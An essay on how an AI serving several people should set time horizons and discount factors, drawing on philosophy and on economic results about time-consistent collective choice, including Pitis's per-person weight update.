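| | Age | Likely years left | Years ahead they care about |
|---|---|---|---|
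| Ana | 25 | 60 | 50 |
| Bill | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Carol | 85 | 5 | 80 |

A horizon is different from a life expectancy. Bill and Carol will probably live equally long, but an AI that set horizons by age would ignore most of what Carol cares about. If Bill has a 15% chance of dying each year, he has a 38% chance of being alive in six years, but an AI that fixed his end date at five years would have saved nothing for his care. An AI that already predicts who will be alive doesn't need to cut off Bill's future as well, because that would count his risk of dying twice.

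Impatience is also different from having a short horizon. Parfit (1984) describes a "bias towards the near", in which people care less about an event the later it comes, with the steepest drop for events about to happen. As with hyperbolic discounting, even a distant event keeps some weight. Ana can spend her wages on payday and still dread being poor at 70. A discount factor can represent this pattern, but a five-year cut-off can't because it gives no weight to anything later.

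Caring about what happens after one's death can lengthen a horizon, as it does for Carol, and this concern need not be about family. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, mentions the view that destroying an artist's work after the artist's death can make the artist's life go worse, because it lowers the value of the years spent on the work. If Bill had painted murals and wanted them to last, his interests could outlive him by centuries. But the AI would still need to know that the murals are all he cares about in those centuries, which a horizon alone doesn't specify.

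The argument for separate horizons has three premises: an AI should serve people according to what they care about, people differ in how far ahead they care, and any common horizon misrepresents some of them. A ten-year horizon, for example, would misrepresent Ana and Carol. If all three premises are true, the AI should use a separate horizon for each person.

The idea goes back at least to December 2007, when Freeman explained why a fixed discount rate could make his AI put off all gratification. He thought there was probably a reasonable solution in which the AI guesses how to discount time while it guesses people's utilities. Since his AI guesses a utility for each person, it could easily guess a discount rate for each person too. But Freeman didn't say in that message whether he meant one rate per person or one rate that best explains everybody's behaviour, and he didn't mention separate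 horizons. In April 2008, he was still writing about a single horizon for the AI, shorter than that of the people it served. The argument for per-person horizons extends his suggestion in a way he may not have intended.

### Should an AI serve people by what they care about?

Suppose Ana cared only about the next five years. An AI that followed that preference might spend her pension contributions on holidays, leaving her with no money at 70. The 70-year-old is also Ana, so she would have reason to complain.

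Many philosophers would take the older Ana's side. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink, 2010) defines *temporal neutrality* as equal concern for all parts of a person's life, so that the timing of a benefit doesn't matter in itself. Brink quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Sidgwick allowed that a person can reasonably prefer a present good because it is more certain, or give more weight to a later week because they will be better able to enjoy it, but neither involves pure time preference. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* points out that John Rawls, who disagreed with Sidgwick about many things, agreed with him about temporal neutrality.

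The Cambridge economists Frank Ramsey and A. C. Pigou thought pure time preference was a failure of imagination. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Pigou wrote that people who have it see their own future through a defective telescope. Lloyd cites experiments that give Pigou some support. People often imagine a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same event today, and they tend to picture their future selves somewhat as they picture other people. If Ana neglects her old age because she can't imagine it, an AI that plans with her horizon will make the same mistake.

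An AI might be in a good position to correct it. Brink quotes Adam Smith's description of an impartial spectator who isn't worn out by a person's present work and so sees the person's present and future from nearly the same distance.

Making people wait is usually justified by compensation. Ana is compensated if she gives up a holiday for a better pension, but Bill gets nothing back if he gives up a holiday for Ana's pension. Robert Nozick used this difference to argue against adding up benefits across people as if they were stages of one life. Temporal neutrality about a single life therefore requires the AI to count all of Ana's life and all of Bill's, but doesn't require it to take from Bill to help Ana. It also gives them separate horizons, sixty years for Ana and however long Bill lives for Bill, whatever either of them says.

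Temporal neutrality is harder to prove than its popularity suggests. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines Garfield, who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. Pain feels the same to him on either day, but he wants none on Mondays. The natural objection that his preference is arbitrary assumes that a rational preference needs a reason, which David Hume denied. Hume still faulted preferences based on false beliefs, and others who share his view would also fault preferences that contradict each other. A steady 5% discount on one's own future has neither fault. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the main arguments on both sides.

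The AI therefore can't be very confident that a short horizon is irrational. But the older Ana has a complaint whether or not the younger one was irrational. If an AI takes its horizon from Ana every year, Ana at 25 can spend money that Ana at 70 would otherwise have, and Ana at 70 can't do the same to her younger self.

### What 5% a year adds up to

A discount rate looks much worse when it is applied to other people's welfare. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that it can't be 5% more important for a poor family to have clean water this year than for a similar family to have it next year, and he compared such discounting to racial discrimination. He calculated that at a 5% annual rate, it would be worth saving one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later, because 1/0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 169. After 4,490 years, the ratio reaches a googol (10¹⁰⁰).

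The same calculation applies to the past. The philosopher Giordano Bruno was burned at the stake in 1600. Someone in 2008 who discounted at 5% a year should have been willing to burn 1,226,786,652 living people to save him.

Yudkowsky accepted that people should value later money less when prices rise, when they could invest the money instead, or when a catastrophe might destroy it. Lenders would ask for interest even without pure time preference if they could invest their money elsewhere. Lending and borrowing at about 5% therefore doesn't show that people prefer the present by that much, contrary to one reader's objection.

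The figures are less shocking within a single life. At a discount rate of 5% a year, Ana gives a benefit at age 85 about 1/22 of the weight she gives the same benefit today. That may be unwise, but she is the one who loses by it. The figure of 168 victims arises only if the AI uses her rate to decide how much strangers in the next century count.

Ana's impatience about her own life is also a poor guide to what she wants for strangers. Lloyd cites a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient for themselves discounted the benefits of public policies less. Bechtel and colleagues found no correlation between people's patience with money and their support for four policies aimed at the future. An AI with per-person discount factors would therefore need at least two for each person, one for the person's own life and one for what they want for others.

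### Do nearby people have a stronger claim?

Lloyd defends the unpopular view that people have a stronger duty to save those who are closer to them in time. He imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. One will kill all 5,000 people in a town five days from now, and the other will kill all 6,000 people in another town seventy years from now. She can stop only one, and many people Lloyd has asked think she should stop the first.

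This intuition supports a much lower rate than 5%. A discount of about 0.26% a year is enough to make 5,000 people now outweigh 6,000 people in seventy years. At 5%, she would have to save the 5,000 even if the second town had 180,000 people.

Surveys also suggest low discount rates. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution next year and one a hundred years from now "equally bad". Yet when respondents were asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, or a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick suspected that asking the question suggests to people that future lives should count for less. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would still be saving anyone in a hundred years.

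Lloyd explains the duty using what he calls a *region of moral concern*, all the events a person could still affect. The woman in the bunker and the people in the first town five days from now can affect nearly all the same events. People in the second town seventy years from now can do nothing about the decades in between. Lloyd thinks sharing responsibility for those decades can create a special obligation, much as friendship or nationality does. He admits he can't yet define how much two regions overlap. This is a serious gap because the future may last for billions of years, which would make seventy years a tiny part of what either group could affect.

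He also rejects geometric discounting. At 5% a year, one person today would outweigh a billion people about 400 years from now, which he finds extremely implausible. He thinks the weight should fall towards a minimum above zero, because everyone has some claim to help however distant they are.

That minimum makes the duty time-inconsistent. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0.5, with its distance from 0.5 shrinking by 5% a year. Someone can arrange to save either 100 people in fifty years or 120 people in seventy years. Today, saving the 120 has the higher weighted total, about 62 to 54, but fifty years later saving the 100 does, by 100 to about 82. Lloyd accepts and defends this kind of reversal.

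Even if Lloyd is right that favouring the near future isn't always a mistake, his view doesn't support per-person horizons. On his view, the discount depends on the time between the choice and the benefit. A benefit to Ana next year and one to Bill next year are both one year away, so the AI would use the same discount curve for both.

### Do people really differ in how far ahead they care?

People's choices often make them look more short-sighted than they are. Podgorski gives the example of a restaurant voucher that is valid in a year. Someone may value it less than dinner tonight because the restaurant could close or their tastes could change, even if they have no pure time preference.

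Poverty can have the same effect. Suppose Ana needs more money to pay this month's rent, or she will owe an $80 late fee. She takes $100 today over $150 in a month because the fee would reduce the $150 to $70. An AI that inferred her discount factor from this choice would multiply the value of her benefits by two thirds for each month of delay, and anything a year away would count for less than 1%. It would then do little for her future, so she would be more likely to be short of money next year and make the same choice again. A small loan would help her more than having the AI plan over a short horizon.

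Some differences would remain even if everybody were safe and well off. Carol would still care about her grandchildren's old age, and Bill wouldn't. So the premise is true, but it doesn't follow that a person's impatience shows how far ahead they care.

An AI could try to guess someone's horizon from a description of them, but language models have done this badly so far. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* told 12 models to answer as, for example, a man, someone living in Iran or a finance minister, then offered them small sums of money at different dates. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini shifted clearly when told to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. No model varied its answers by location. An AI that gave Iranians a shorter horizon than Europeans would only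 be stereotyping them, though the researchers consider the lack of variation a failure to personalise. They didn't test age, the description that would matter most for Bill and Carol.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found that a description can also have the opposite of its intended effect. When the researchers told a small model to answer as a heroin user, it became more impulsive. A larger model from the same family became less impulsive, apparently because it drew on stories of recovery.

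Developers may be able to skip the description and adjust a model's patience directly. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates short-term from long-term answers, then strengthens or weakens it. The researchers asked the steered model whether a user should take one sum now or a different sum later, using 768 combinations of amounts and delays, and report that the steering also affected this kind of advice. A company could use such a control to give each user a separate horizon, or to make all its users less patient, perhaps without their noticing.

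### Does a common horizon leave anyone out?

A ten-year horizon leaves out seventy of the years that Carol cares about. A designer could fix this by giving the AI a common horizon of a hundred years. Bill doesn't care what happens in year 40, so his utility for that year adds the same amount to every plan's total and doesn't affect which plan the AI picks.

In general, the AI multiplies each person's utility in each year by a weight and adds up the results, so only the product of weight and utility affects its choices. Giving Bill's utility in year 40 a weight of zero leads to the same choices as giving it a normal weight and making it the same whatever happens. A common horizon therefore misrepresents people only if it is shorter than the longest individual horizon. Even a shorter one might work if the AI values the state of the world at the horizon by what people want to happen afterwards.

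Peter made a similar point about another part of Freeman's design. Freeman had worried about whether the AI would pay the grocer when it fetched somebody's food. Peter replied that if property rights are good for people, the AI should be able to work this out from what people want. He also complained that Freeman was adjusting parameters to get results that matched our intuitions. By the same reasoning, an AI that understands Carol doesn't need a separate setting to look eighty years ahead for her.

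Relying on each person's utilities also handles surprises better than setting separate horizons. If Bill lives to 95, he will still want dinner, and an AI with a good model of him can foresee this. An AI whose horizon for Bill ends at 90 won't plan for it. Separate horizons would save some computation, since the AI could ignore Bill's interests after year 5, but that benefit is small compared with the risk of leaving him hungry.

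### Five years against fifty

However the AI represents people's horizons, it has to decide how much each person's whole future counts. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to every year that a person cares about. Bill's weights add up to 5 and Ana's to 50. If the AI scales the weights so that each person's total is 1, Bill gets 1/5 for each year and Ana gets 1/50. Bill has ten times Ana's weight in each of the first five years.

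The table compares four things the town could pay for.

| Option | Equal weight per year | Equal totals |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic that gives Bill 4 a year for 5 years | 20 | 4 |
| A college that gives Ana 1 a year for 50 years | 50 | 1 |
| A treat this year worth 1 to Bill | 1 | 0.2 |
| A treat this year worth 9 to Ana | 9 | 0.18 |

If every year gets equal weight, the college beats the clinic, even though Bill would gain four times as much as Ana in every year he has left, and nothing compensates him for the loss. If each person's total weight is equal, the clinic wins, but a small treat for Bill also wins over one that Ana would enjoy nine times as much.

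Carol's case is a strong argument against giving each person the same total weight. Because she cares about eighty years, her weight for each year is 1/80, a sixteenth of Bill's. If both of them need the same painkiller this year and the town has one dose, Bill gets it only because Carol loves her grandchildren. Equal weight per year has the opposite fault, because the grandchildren count once as residents and again through Carol. Children with fond grandparents therefore get more from the town than orphans do. The AI could avoid this by weighing Carol's own life separately from her wishes for other people.

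If the AI rescales the totals every year, the gap between Bill and Ana widens. After four years Bill has one year left and Ana has 46, so his weight is 46 times hers. Because the ratio between their weights keeps changing, the AI will also abandon plans it made earlier.

Freeman's scale for each person's utility, which runs from 0 to 1,023, doesn't settle the question. If the scale applies to one year, Bill's future can be worth at most 5,115 and Ana's 51,150. If it applies to a person's entire future, each of their futures can be worth at most 1,023. A programmer could choose between these without noticing that they were deciding how to treat old people.

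Equal weight per year seems better for benefits that begin and end within a year, since nobody should get less pain relief because they have a long future. Lasting benefits are harder to weigh. Someone who thinks fairness applies to whole lives could add that Bill has already had 85 years and Ana 25, which favours the college.

### Reasons to misstate a horizon

Both rules reward people for lying. If every year gets equal weight, a person can make their wishes count for more by claiming a long horizon. Suppose Bill wants the town to name its library after him. If he says he cares about the name for the next eighty years instead of five, his wish counts sixteen times as much.

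With equal totals, people can get more weight in the current year by claiming a short horizon. If Ana says that she cares only about this year, her weight for the year rises from 1/50 to 1, which is five times Bill's. She can say the same next year. The best response for Bill and everyone else is to claim one year too. They all end up with the same weight, but the AI now looks only one year ahead, and the town never builds anything that takes longer.

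The designer could hold people to what they say, so that someone who claims a one-year horizon gets nothing after the first year. This would stop the lying only if people believed that the AI would abandon Ana at 26, and a decent designer wouldn't build an AI that would do that.

### Children and people not yet born

Carol's youngest grandson is four and cares only about this afternoon. An AI that used his own horizon would never take him to the dentist. It could instead use the horizon he will have as an adult, but then the designer needs to explain why the AI lets a future adult overrule a child and doesn't let Ana at 70 overrule Ana at 25. The child understands less than Ana does at 25, but they differ only in degree, since Ana can't picture her old age very well either.

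Lloyd's argument has an awkward consequence for young children. His regions of moral concern belong only to moral agents, meaning beings with moral duties of their own. He concludes that, other things being equal, moral agents have stronger duties to each other than to other beings. If a four-year-old isn't yet a moral agent, then an adult has a stronger duty to save Ana than to save the child. Lloyd keeps a general duty to save everyone, so the child still counts, but many people would sooner reject the argument than accept that ranking.

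People who don't exist yet have no preferences for the AI to consult. If the AI measures horizons from today, someone born in sixty years matters only because living people such as Carol care about them, and nobody in the town cares about anyone after year 80. If each person's horizon starts at birth, the AI has to look eighty years past the birth of the last person it counts, and the sum never ends if new generations keep being born. In an economy that keeps growing, the AI could then have a reason to save everything for later generations, as Freeman's AI saves its fund, so the designer would still need a common limit.

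### One horizon for a whole society

A proposal posted on a web forum in 2025 instead gives an entire society one discount factor, δ, and a set of weights for how much different groups count. An assembly of experts would set the permitted ranges once or twice a year, public feedback would adjust the values within them, and a constitution would limit both. The author wants to correct people's short-sightedness rather than copy it, so δ can be greater than 1.

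One example is a hydroelectric dam that would bring cheap power and jobs now but damage the environment later. An AI with δ = 0.9 that gives little weight to distant people recommends building it, while an AI with δ = 1.02 that gives extra weight to future people and animals recommends leaving the river alone.

A factor above 1 makes later events count for more. At 1.02 a year, a benefit in a century has about seven times the weight of the same benefit today. A steady income then has no finite total, and an AI that can save a benefit for later always has a reason to wait another year. In reply to a comment about uncertainty, the author suggested ignoring anything more than 250 years away unless the AI's confidence in its forecast is above 15%. But a benefit in year 250 would have 141 times the weight of one today, or 21 times after allowing for 15% confidence, while a benefit a year later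 with the same confidence would have none. The AI would focus on the last few years before the cut-off, at the expense of everyone alive now.

A society-wide factor removes the reward for lying about one's own horizon and gives Ana and Bill the same weight in any year. The dispute is then over who sets the factor, and the author acknowledges that a lobby could capture the experts or the public vote. The proposal also lets people opt in to policies with a different δ.

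Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, notes that many public institutions commit to a fixed schedule of discount rates, and asks what could justify this when the officials who apply it are replaced by others with different tastes. An AI that used this year's δ for a century would raise the same question about the people who chose that δ.

The town doesn't have to choose between these approaches when it can make a separate decision for each person. For example, it can give Ana and Bill savings plans with different horizons. But it does have to choose when deciding whether to dam the river, because the same decision applies to both Bill and Carol.

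## Combining people who look different distances ahead

For a shared decision like the dam, an AI has to combine what people want into a single ranking of its options. The simplest way is to add up each person's discounted benefits. But an AI that ranks options by this total can change its plans even when none of the people would change theirs.

Suppose two of the town's residents, Dan and Ella, are the same age and both discount geometrically. Dan's discount factor is 0.5 a year and Ella's is 0.9. The town can hold a festival this year worth 10 to each of them, or one next year worth 12 to each. Dan values the later festival at 6, so he wants the earlier one. Ella values it at 10.8, so she would rather wait. An AI that gives them equal weight gets a total of 20 for this year and 16.8 for next year, so it holds the festival this year.

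If the choice is instead between a festival worth 10 in ten years and one worth 12 in eleven, Dan still wants the earlier one and Ella still wants the later one. But the AI now prefers to wait, because it values the later festival at 3.77 and the earlier one at 3.50. If it goes back to equal weights every year, it keeps this plan until the earlier festival is two years away, then switches to the earlier one.

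The AI changes its mind because the group discounts less steeply at longer delays.

| Delay in years | Dan's weight | Ella's weight | Average weight | Multiplied by this for one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

At a delay of ten years, Dan gives the future almost no weight, so nearly all of the total comes from Ella. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this happens in any group whose members share a utility function but have different discount factors. As the delay grows, the group's discount factor approaches that of its most patient member. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay *d* is exactly 1/(1 + *d*), which is hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.

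A group of consistent people can therefore look like one impulsive person. A language model that imitates many writers might produce the same curve, which is another possible explanation for GPT-4o's hyperbolic answers about money.

The effect matters most for long projects. If one person discounts at 1% a year and another at 7%, the pair discounts next year at 4%, but by year 100 it discounts each further year at only about 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman studied such falling group rates in "Gamma Discounting" (2001), which Jackson and Yariv cite.

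### Keeping the old weights or starting again

Dan and Ella both pass Lattimore and Hutter's test for time consistency, which requires each later list of weights to be a multiple of the first. After a year, every future event is a year closer, so Dan's weights have all doubled and Ella's have all grown by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But because these factors differ, no single factor turns their old combined weights into the new ones.

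The AI can stay consistent by using the weights from the first year forever. After ten years, Dan's benefits would have only about 0.3% of the weight of Ella's. If the town had one dose of a painkiller that year, Dan would need to gain 357 times as much as Ella to get it.

If the AI resets the weights to be equal every year, Dan's influence never fades, but the AI breaks its plans. In the festival example, keeping the plan to wait takes 0.004 from Dan and gives Ella 0.28 by the first year's weights, so the plan seems excellent. In year ten, waiting takes 4 from Dan and gives Ella 0.8. Dan would happily have accepted the plan when he was younger, even though he bears the loss later.

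Separate horizons cause this problem only if they move forward as time passes. In the last table of residents, Bill cared about the next 5 years and Carol about the next 80. If the AI turns these into fixed end dates, each of years 1 to 5 has a total weight of 2 and each of years 6 to 80 has a weight of 1. The AI can use the same weights in every later year, so it is time consistent, although Bill's preferences have no weight from year 6 on.

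Suppose instead that the AI always looks 5 years ahead for Bill and 80 for Carol, counting the present year. In year 1, year 5 has a weight of 2 because it falls within both horizons, while year 6 has a weight of 1 because it falls only within Carol's. In year 2, both years have a weight of 2. If the AI can give each resident 10 in year 5 or 12 in year 6, it first chooses year 5, by 20 to 12, then switches to year 6 a year later, by 24 to 20. With the ever-growing reward in Hutter's example, it always plans to stop four years later and never does. Carol's long horizon doesn't prevent this, because the combined weight still halves where Bill's horizon ends.

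### A day of play that never ends

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how badly this can turn out for an AI with several objectives or several people to serve. In its example, the "Procrastinator's Peril", a person can either work or play each day. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, since most of the pleasure comes from playing today. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The person adds up the two values.

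| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. The next day, the person faces the same table and decides to play for one more day. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan of the four.

The example is a problem for the standard reinforcement learning setup. A *state* is a description of the current situation, and a reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In the example, the state is the same every day, so a Markovian reward for playing must be the same on day 1 and day 100. When rewards are Markovian and an agent uses one discount factor, at least one best plan always takes the same action in the same state. But the best plan here is to play on the first day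 and work on the second, so the agent has to remember whether it has already played.

### Why the present state isn't enough

Pitis proves that the trouble isn't specific to adding things up. He starts with four axioms:

1. Each person ranks uncertain prospects coherently, and so does the group. A ranking can't contradict itself, mixing both options with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't reverse it, and no outcome is so extreme that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
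2. Each person, and the group, ranks tomorrow's options today in the same way as they will rank them tomorrow.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the group is indifferent too.
4. The method works for any set of individual preferences that satisfy the first two axioms, and everyone's preferences can affect the result.

No group ranking can satisfy all four axioms if there are at least three plans to compare, none of which is a random mix of the other two. The proof relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, by which the first and third axioms require the group's value for a prospect to be a weighted sum of individual values, with the same weights in every state. Under the second axiom, the value of a plan today is today's reward plus a discount factor times the plan's value from tomorrow.

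For example, suppose Dan and Ella have equal weights, and two plans starting tomorrow are equally good for Dan, but one is better for Ella by 1. Tomorrow, the group will value that plan 1 more than the other. Today, Ella values it 0.9 more and Dan values the two equally, so the group values it 0.9 more. The group's discount factor must therefore be 0.9. If the plans differ only for Dan, the same reasoning gives a discount factor of 0.5, so no single discount factor fits both cases.

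The argument fails if everyone has the same discount factor, so Pitis concludes that adding up values is fine in that case. Developers often add up objectives without checking this condition. Pitis considers whether there is an "objective" discount factor that an AI should use for everyone, but leaves the question open. His proof also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which is another strong assumption about people who disagree about the future.

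### One extra number for each person

Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the group's weights depend on what has happened before. This drops an assumption that is not among the four axioms, namely that the AI compares prospects in the same way however it reached its present state.

For each person or objective *i*, the AI stores one extra number, *y*ᵢ, which starts at 1. After each step, it updates the number by the rule

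new *y*ᵢ = old *y*ᵢ × γᵢ/*g*,

where γᵢ is that person's discount factor and *g* is the group's. It then multiplies the person's original weight by *y*ᵢ. With *g* = 1, the procrastinator's second day starts with a weight of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person goes to work.

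The scheme needs very little memory. After thirty days of working or playing, the person could have any of about a billion histories, but the AI only has to store two numbers. If the discount factors never change, it doesn't have to store those either, because it can calculate them from the number of days that have passed. Storing the numbers is useful when the discount factor depends on the state or the action. For example, if an action puts Dan in danger, he is less likely to survive to enjoy later benefits, so his number should fall further.

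Pitis's axioms don't determine *g*. The AI could set it to the highest individual discount factor or choose it so that everyone's weights always add up to 1. Under the basic scheme, the value of *g* makes no difference to the AI's choices, because it scales everyone's weights equally. But it affects comparisons of the group's welfare in different states, so Pitis treats choosing it as an ethical question.

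The scheme reproduces the weights that keep Dan and Ella's AI consistent, so it also reduces Dan's weight to 0.3% of Ella's after ten years. It solves the procrastinator's problem because playing every day is bad by every standard the person has, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should give Dan so little weight.

### What the economists' results assume

Economists had already found similar conflicts. Jackson and Yariv study groups that share one stream of benefits, such as a family with one budget. They require the group to accept any change that everyone wants, to rank two streams the same way regardless of when the streams start, and to ignore periods when the streams are identical. Under these conditions, the group's discount factor must match some member's. If every member has a different discount factor, a single member decides everything. Pitis's fourth axiom rules out such a dictator,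 so in his theorem the same kind of conflict leaves no possible group ranking.

Giving the AI the average of people's discount factors breaks the rule about unanimity. Suppose a project gives the town 48 this year, costs 140 next year and gives 100 the year after. Dan values it at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 and Ella at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3, so they both want it. With their average discount factor of 0.7, the AI values it at 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 and turns it down. A project like this exists for any discount factor between Dan's and Ella's.

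Voting doesn't help either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. Plan A changes nothing. Plan B adds 1 this year, subtracts 6 next year and adds 6 the year after. Plan C adds 2, subtracts 6 and adds 3 in the same three years. Two of the three voters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so whichever plan is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

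| Voter's discount factor | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. An AI that took a vote whenever someone proposed a change could keep switching from A to B to C and back to A. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), reports that non-dictatorial voting methods in general lead to such cycles.

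Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's "time inconsistency" combines different things, and they separate time consistency from two other properties. Under *time invariance*, the group judges the future in the same way at every date. Under *stationarity*, delaying two options equally doesn't change how the group ranks them today. Any two of the three properties imply the third.

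A group with different discount factors can't be stationary unless one person decides. It can still be time consistent if it gives up time invariance, but then it has to multiply each person's weight by their own discount factor every year. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) gives the same rule for two people. If Dan's and Ella's weights start equal and the AI always scales them to add up to 1, Dan's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, after one year, and Ella's rises to about 0.64. This is Pitis's update with a particular choice of *g*.

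The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for other people, using tokens that stood for early and late rewards and were worth different amounts to different recipients. Three quarters of the subjects favoured early rewards more strongly when the first date was the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, the subjects made one-off choices and never had to revisit an earlier plan. The experiment is good evidence against stationarity, but it doesn't show whether the subjects would have kept their plans.

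Stéphane Zuber's results apply when each person has a separate stream of benefits, such as their own spending. He asks when a planner can respect unanimity, ignore the past and stay time consistent. According to *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), this requires each person's utility to be a sum over time and the planner to use a weighted sum of those utilities. In *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (Zuber, 2011), he finds that the planner's preferences can be stationary only if everyone also has the same constant discount rate.

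People are unlikely to meet that condition, even in one town. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which found that 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country.

### Is it fair for the impatient person to fade?

Millner and Heal defend shrinking weights with a story about twin sisters, one impatient and one patient, who inherit a fortune at 60. A time-consistent planner gives each sister half and never has to revisit the split. A planner who resets the weights returns ten years later, finds that the impatient sister has spent her money, and gives her half of what the patient sister has saved.

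Suppose each sister starts with 100, earns no interest and gets a benefit each year equal to the logarithm of what she spends. The impatient sister, with a discount factor of 0.5, spends half of her remaining money every year, and the patient one, with a discount factor of 0.9, spends a tenth. After ten years they have 0.1 and 34.9 left. The returning planner would give each sister 17.5. If the patient sister knew this, she would have less reason to save, and the planner would have less to share.

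The impatient sister has already had her share, so her small weight later seems fair. Dan has a better complaint if the town's early decisions go against him. He can't enjoy his share of a public park early, and if the first big decision comes in year ten, his weight will be almost zero by then. The argument also treats the younger and older Dan as one person, so that the younger can accept a bargain for both. The older Dan might dispute that, as Ana might at 70.

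Even tiny differences in patience eventually have this effect. If Dan's discount factor were 0.89 and Ella's 0.90, his weight would fall to 1% of hers after about 412 years. Pakhnin describes an economic model in which people live forever. In any allocation that can't be improved for one person without harming another, only the most patient person eventually consumes anything. The others borrow when they are young and spend the rest of time repaying the debt.

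In a version of the model where nobody can borrow, the less patient people still consume at least part of their wages. An AI could use a similar rule, such as never letting anyone give up next year's food for a party tonight, but it would then sometimes refuse a trade that both sides want.

### People born at different times

An AI that runs for a century serves people born after it starts, so it isn't obvious that their benefits should be discounted back to its first year. Calvo and Obstfeld (1988), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes*, showed that when new people keep being born, some ways of adding up welfare give plans that are inconsistent over time. Their working paper, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, suggests restrictions that avoid the problem. The solution economists associate with Calvo and Obstfeld is to discount each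 person's benefits back to that person's birth, even for people who are already alive.

The problem arises even if everyone has the same discount factor. Suppose it is 0.97 per year, Ana is alive today, and a child will be born in ten years. The AI discounts Ana's benefits back to today, but the child's only back to birth, because the child has no earlier life to discount. In year 20, the AI can spend the town's money on a school place worth 10 to the child or a training course worth 12 to Ana. Today, the school place is worth 10 × 0.97¹⁰ = 7.4 and the course 12 × 0.97²⁰ = 6.5, so the AI plans to pay for the school place. In year 20, both benefits are immediate and neither is discounted, so the AI pays for the course instead.

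If the AI discounts both lives back to birth, it always gives a benefit to the ten-year-old child about 2.9 times the weight of the same benefit to Ana at 45, so it keeps its plan to pay for the school. But it also gives a benefit to Ana at 25 about six times the weight of the same benefit to Bill at 85 in the same year.

A designer can partly correct this by giving each generation its own weight. Millner and Heal write out a welfare function of this kind. If everyone has the discount factor γ, a person born in year *s* has a weight in year *t* of

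*y*(*s*) × γ^(*t* − *s*),

where *y*(*s*) is the weight of that generation. If *y*(*s*) is always 1, every generation counts equally over its whole life, but old people count less than young people in any given year. If *y*(*s*) = γˢ, the weight becomes γᵗ, so everyone alive in the same year counts equally. But with γ = 0.97, a person born fifty years later than another then has only about 22% of the other's weight over a whole life. No choice of *y*(*s*) removes both inequalities unless γ is 1.

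The problem is worse when people have different discount factors. If Dan and Ella are both 40, Dan has the lower discount factor, and the AI discounts back to birth, then it gives Dan about one 16-billionth of Ella's weight unless the designer adjusts for this. The adjustment can make their weights equal in one year, but Dan's will start shrinking relative to Ella's again the next year.

The table sets out which requirement each reply drops.

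| Reply | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Reset everyone to equal weights each year | Keeping to the original plan |
| Use one person's discount factor and preferences | Giving other people a say |
| Use an average discount factor | Accepting changes that everyone wants |
| Shrink each weight by that person's discount factor (Millner and Heal, Pitis) | Judging the future in the same way at every date |
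| Discount every life back to birth (Calvo and Obstfeld) | Measuring delay from the present for people already alive |

Generations may not follow any of these rules in practice. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Its present citizens will probably decide how much to extract by trading off their own views about the future. People who aren't yet born have no say in that decision, and the next generation will decide again based on its own views. Millner and Heal think this is a plausible description of how people behave, but they don't claim people should behave this way.

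### Letting old preferences fade

Keeping the original weights forever gives the AI's first users control over everyone who comes later. Pitis considers this a strong argument against full consistency over long periods, since people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. He proposes two compromises.

One option is to follow a plan for *N* steps and then reset the weights. Playing for one day and working for the next thirty is already better for the procrastinator than working every day, whatever happens afterwards, so a long enough commitment gives most of the benefit. But the procrastinator takes another day off at every reset.

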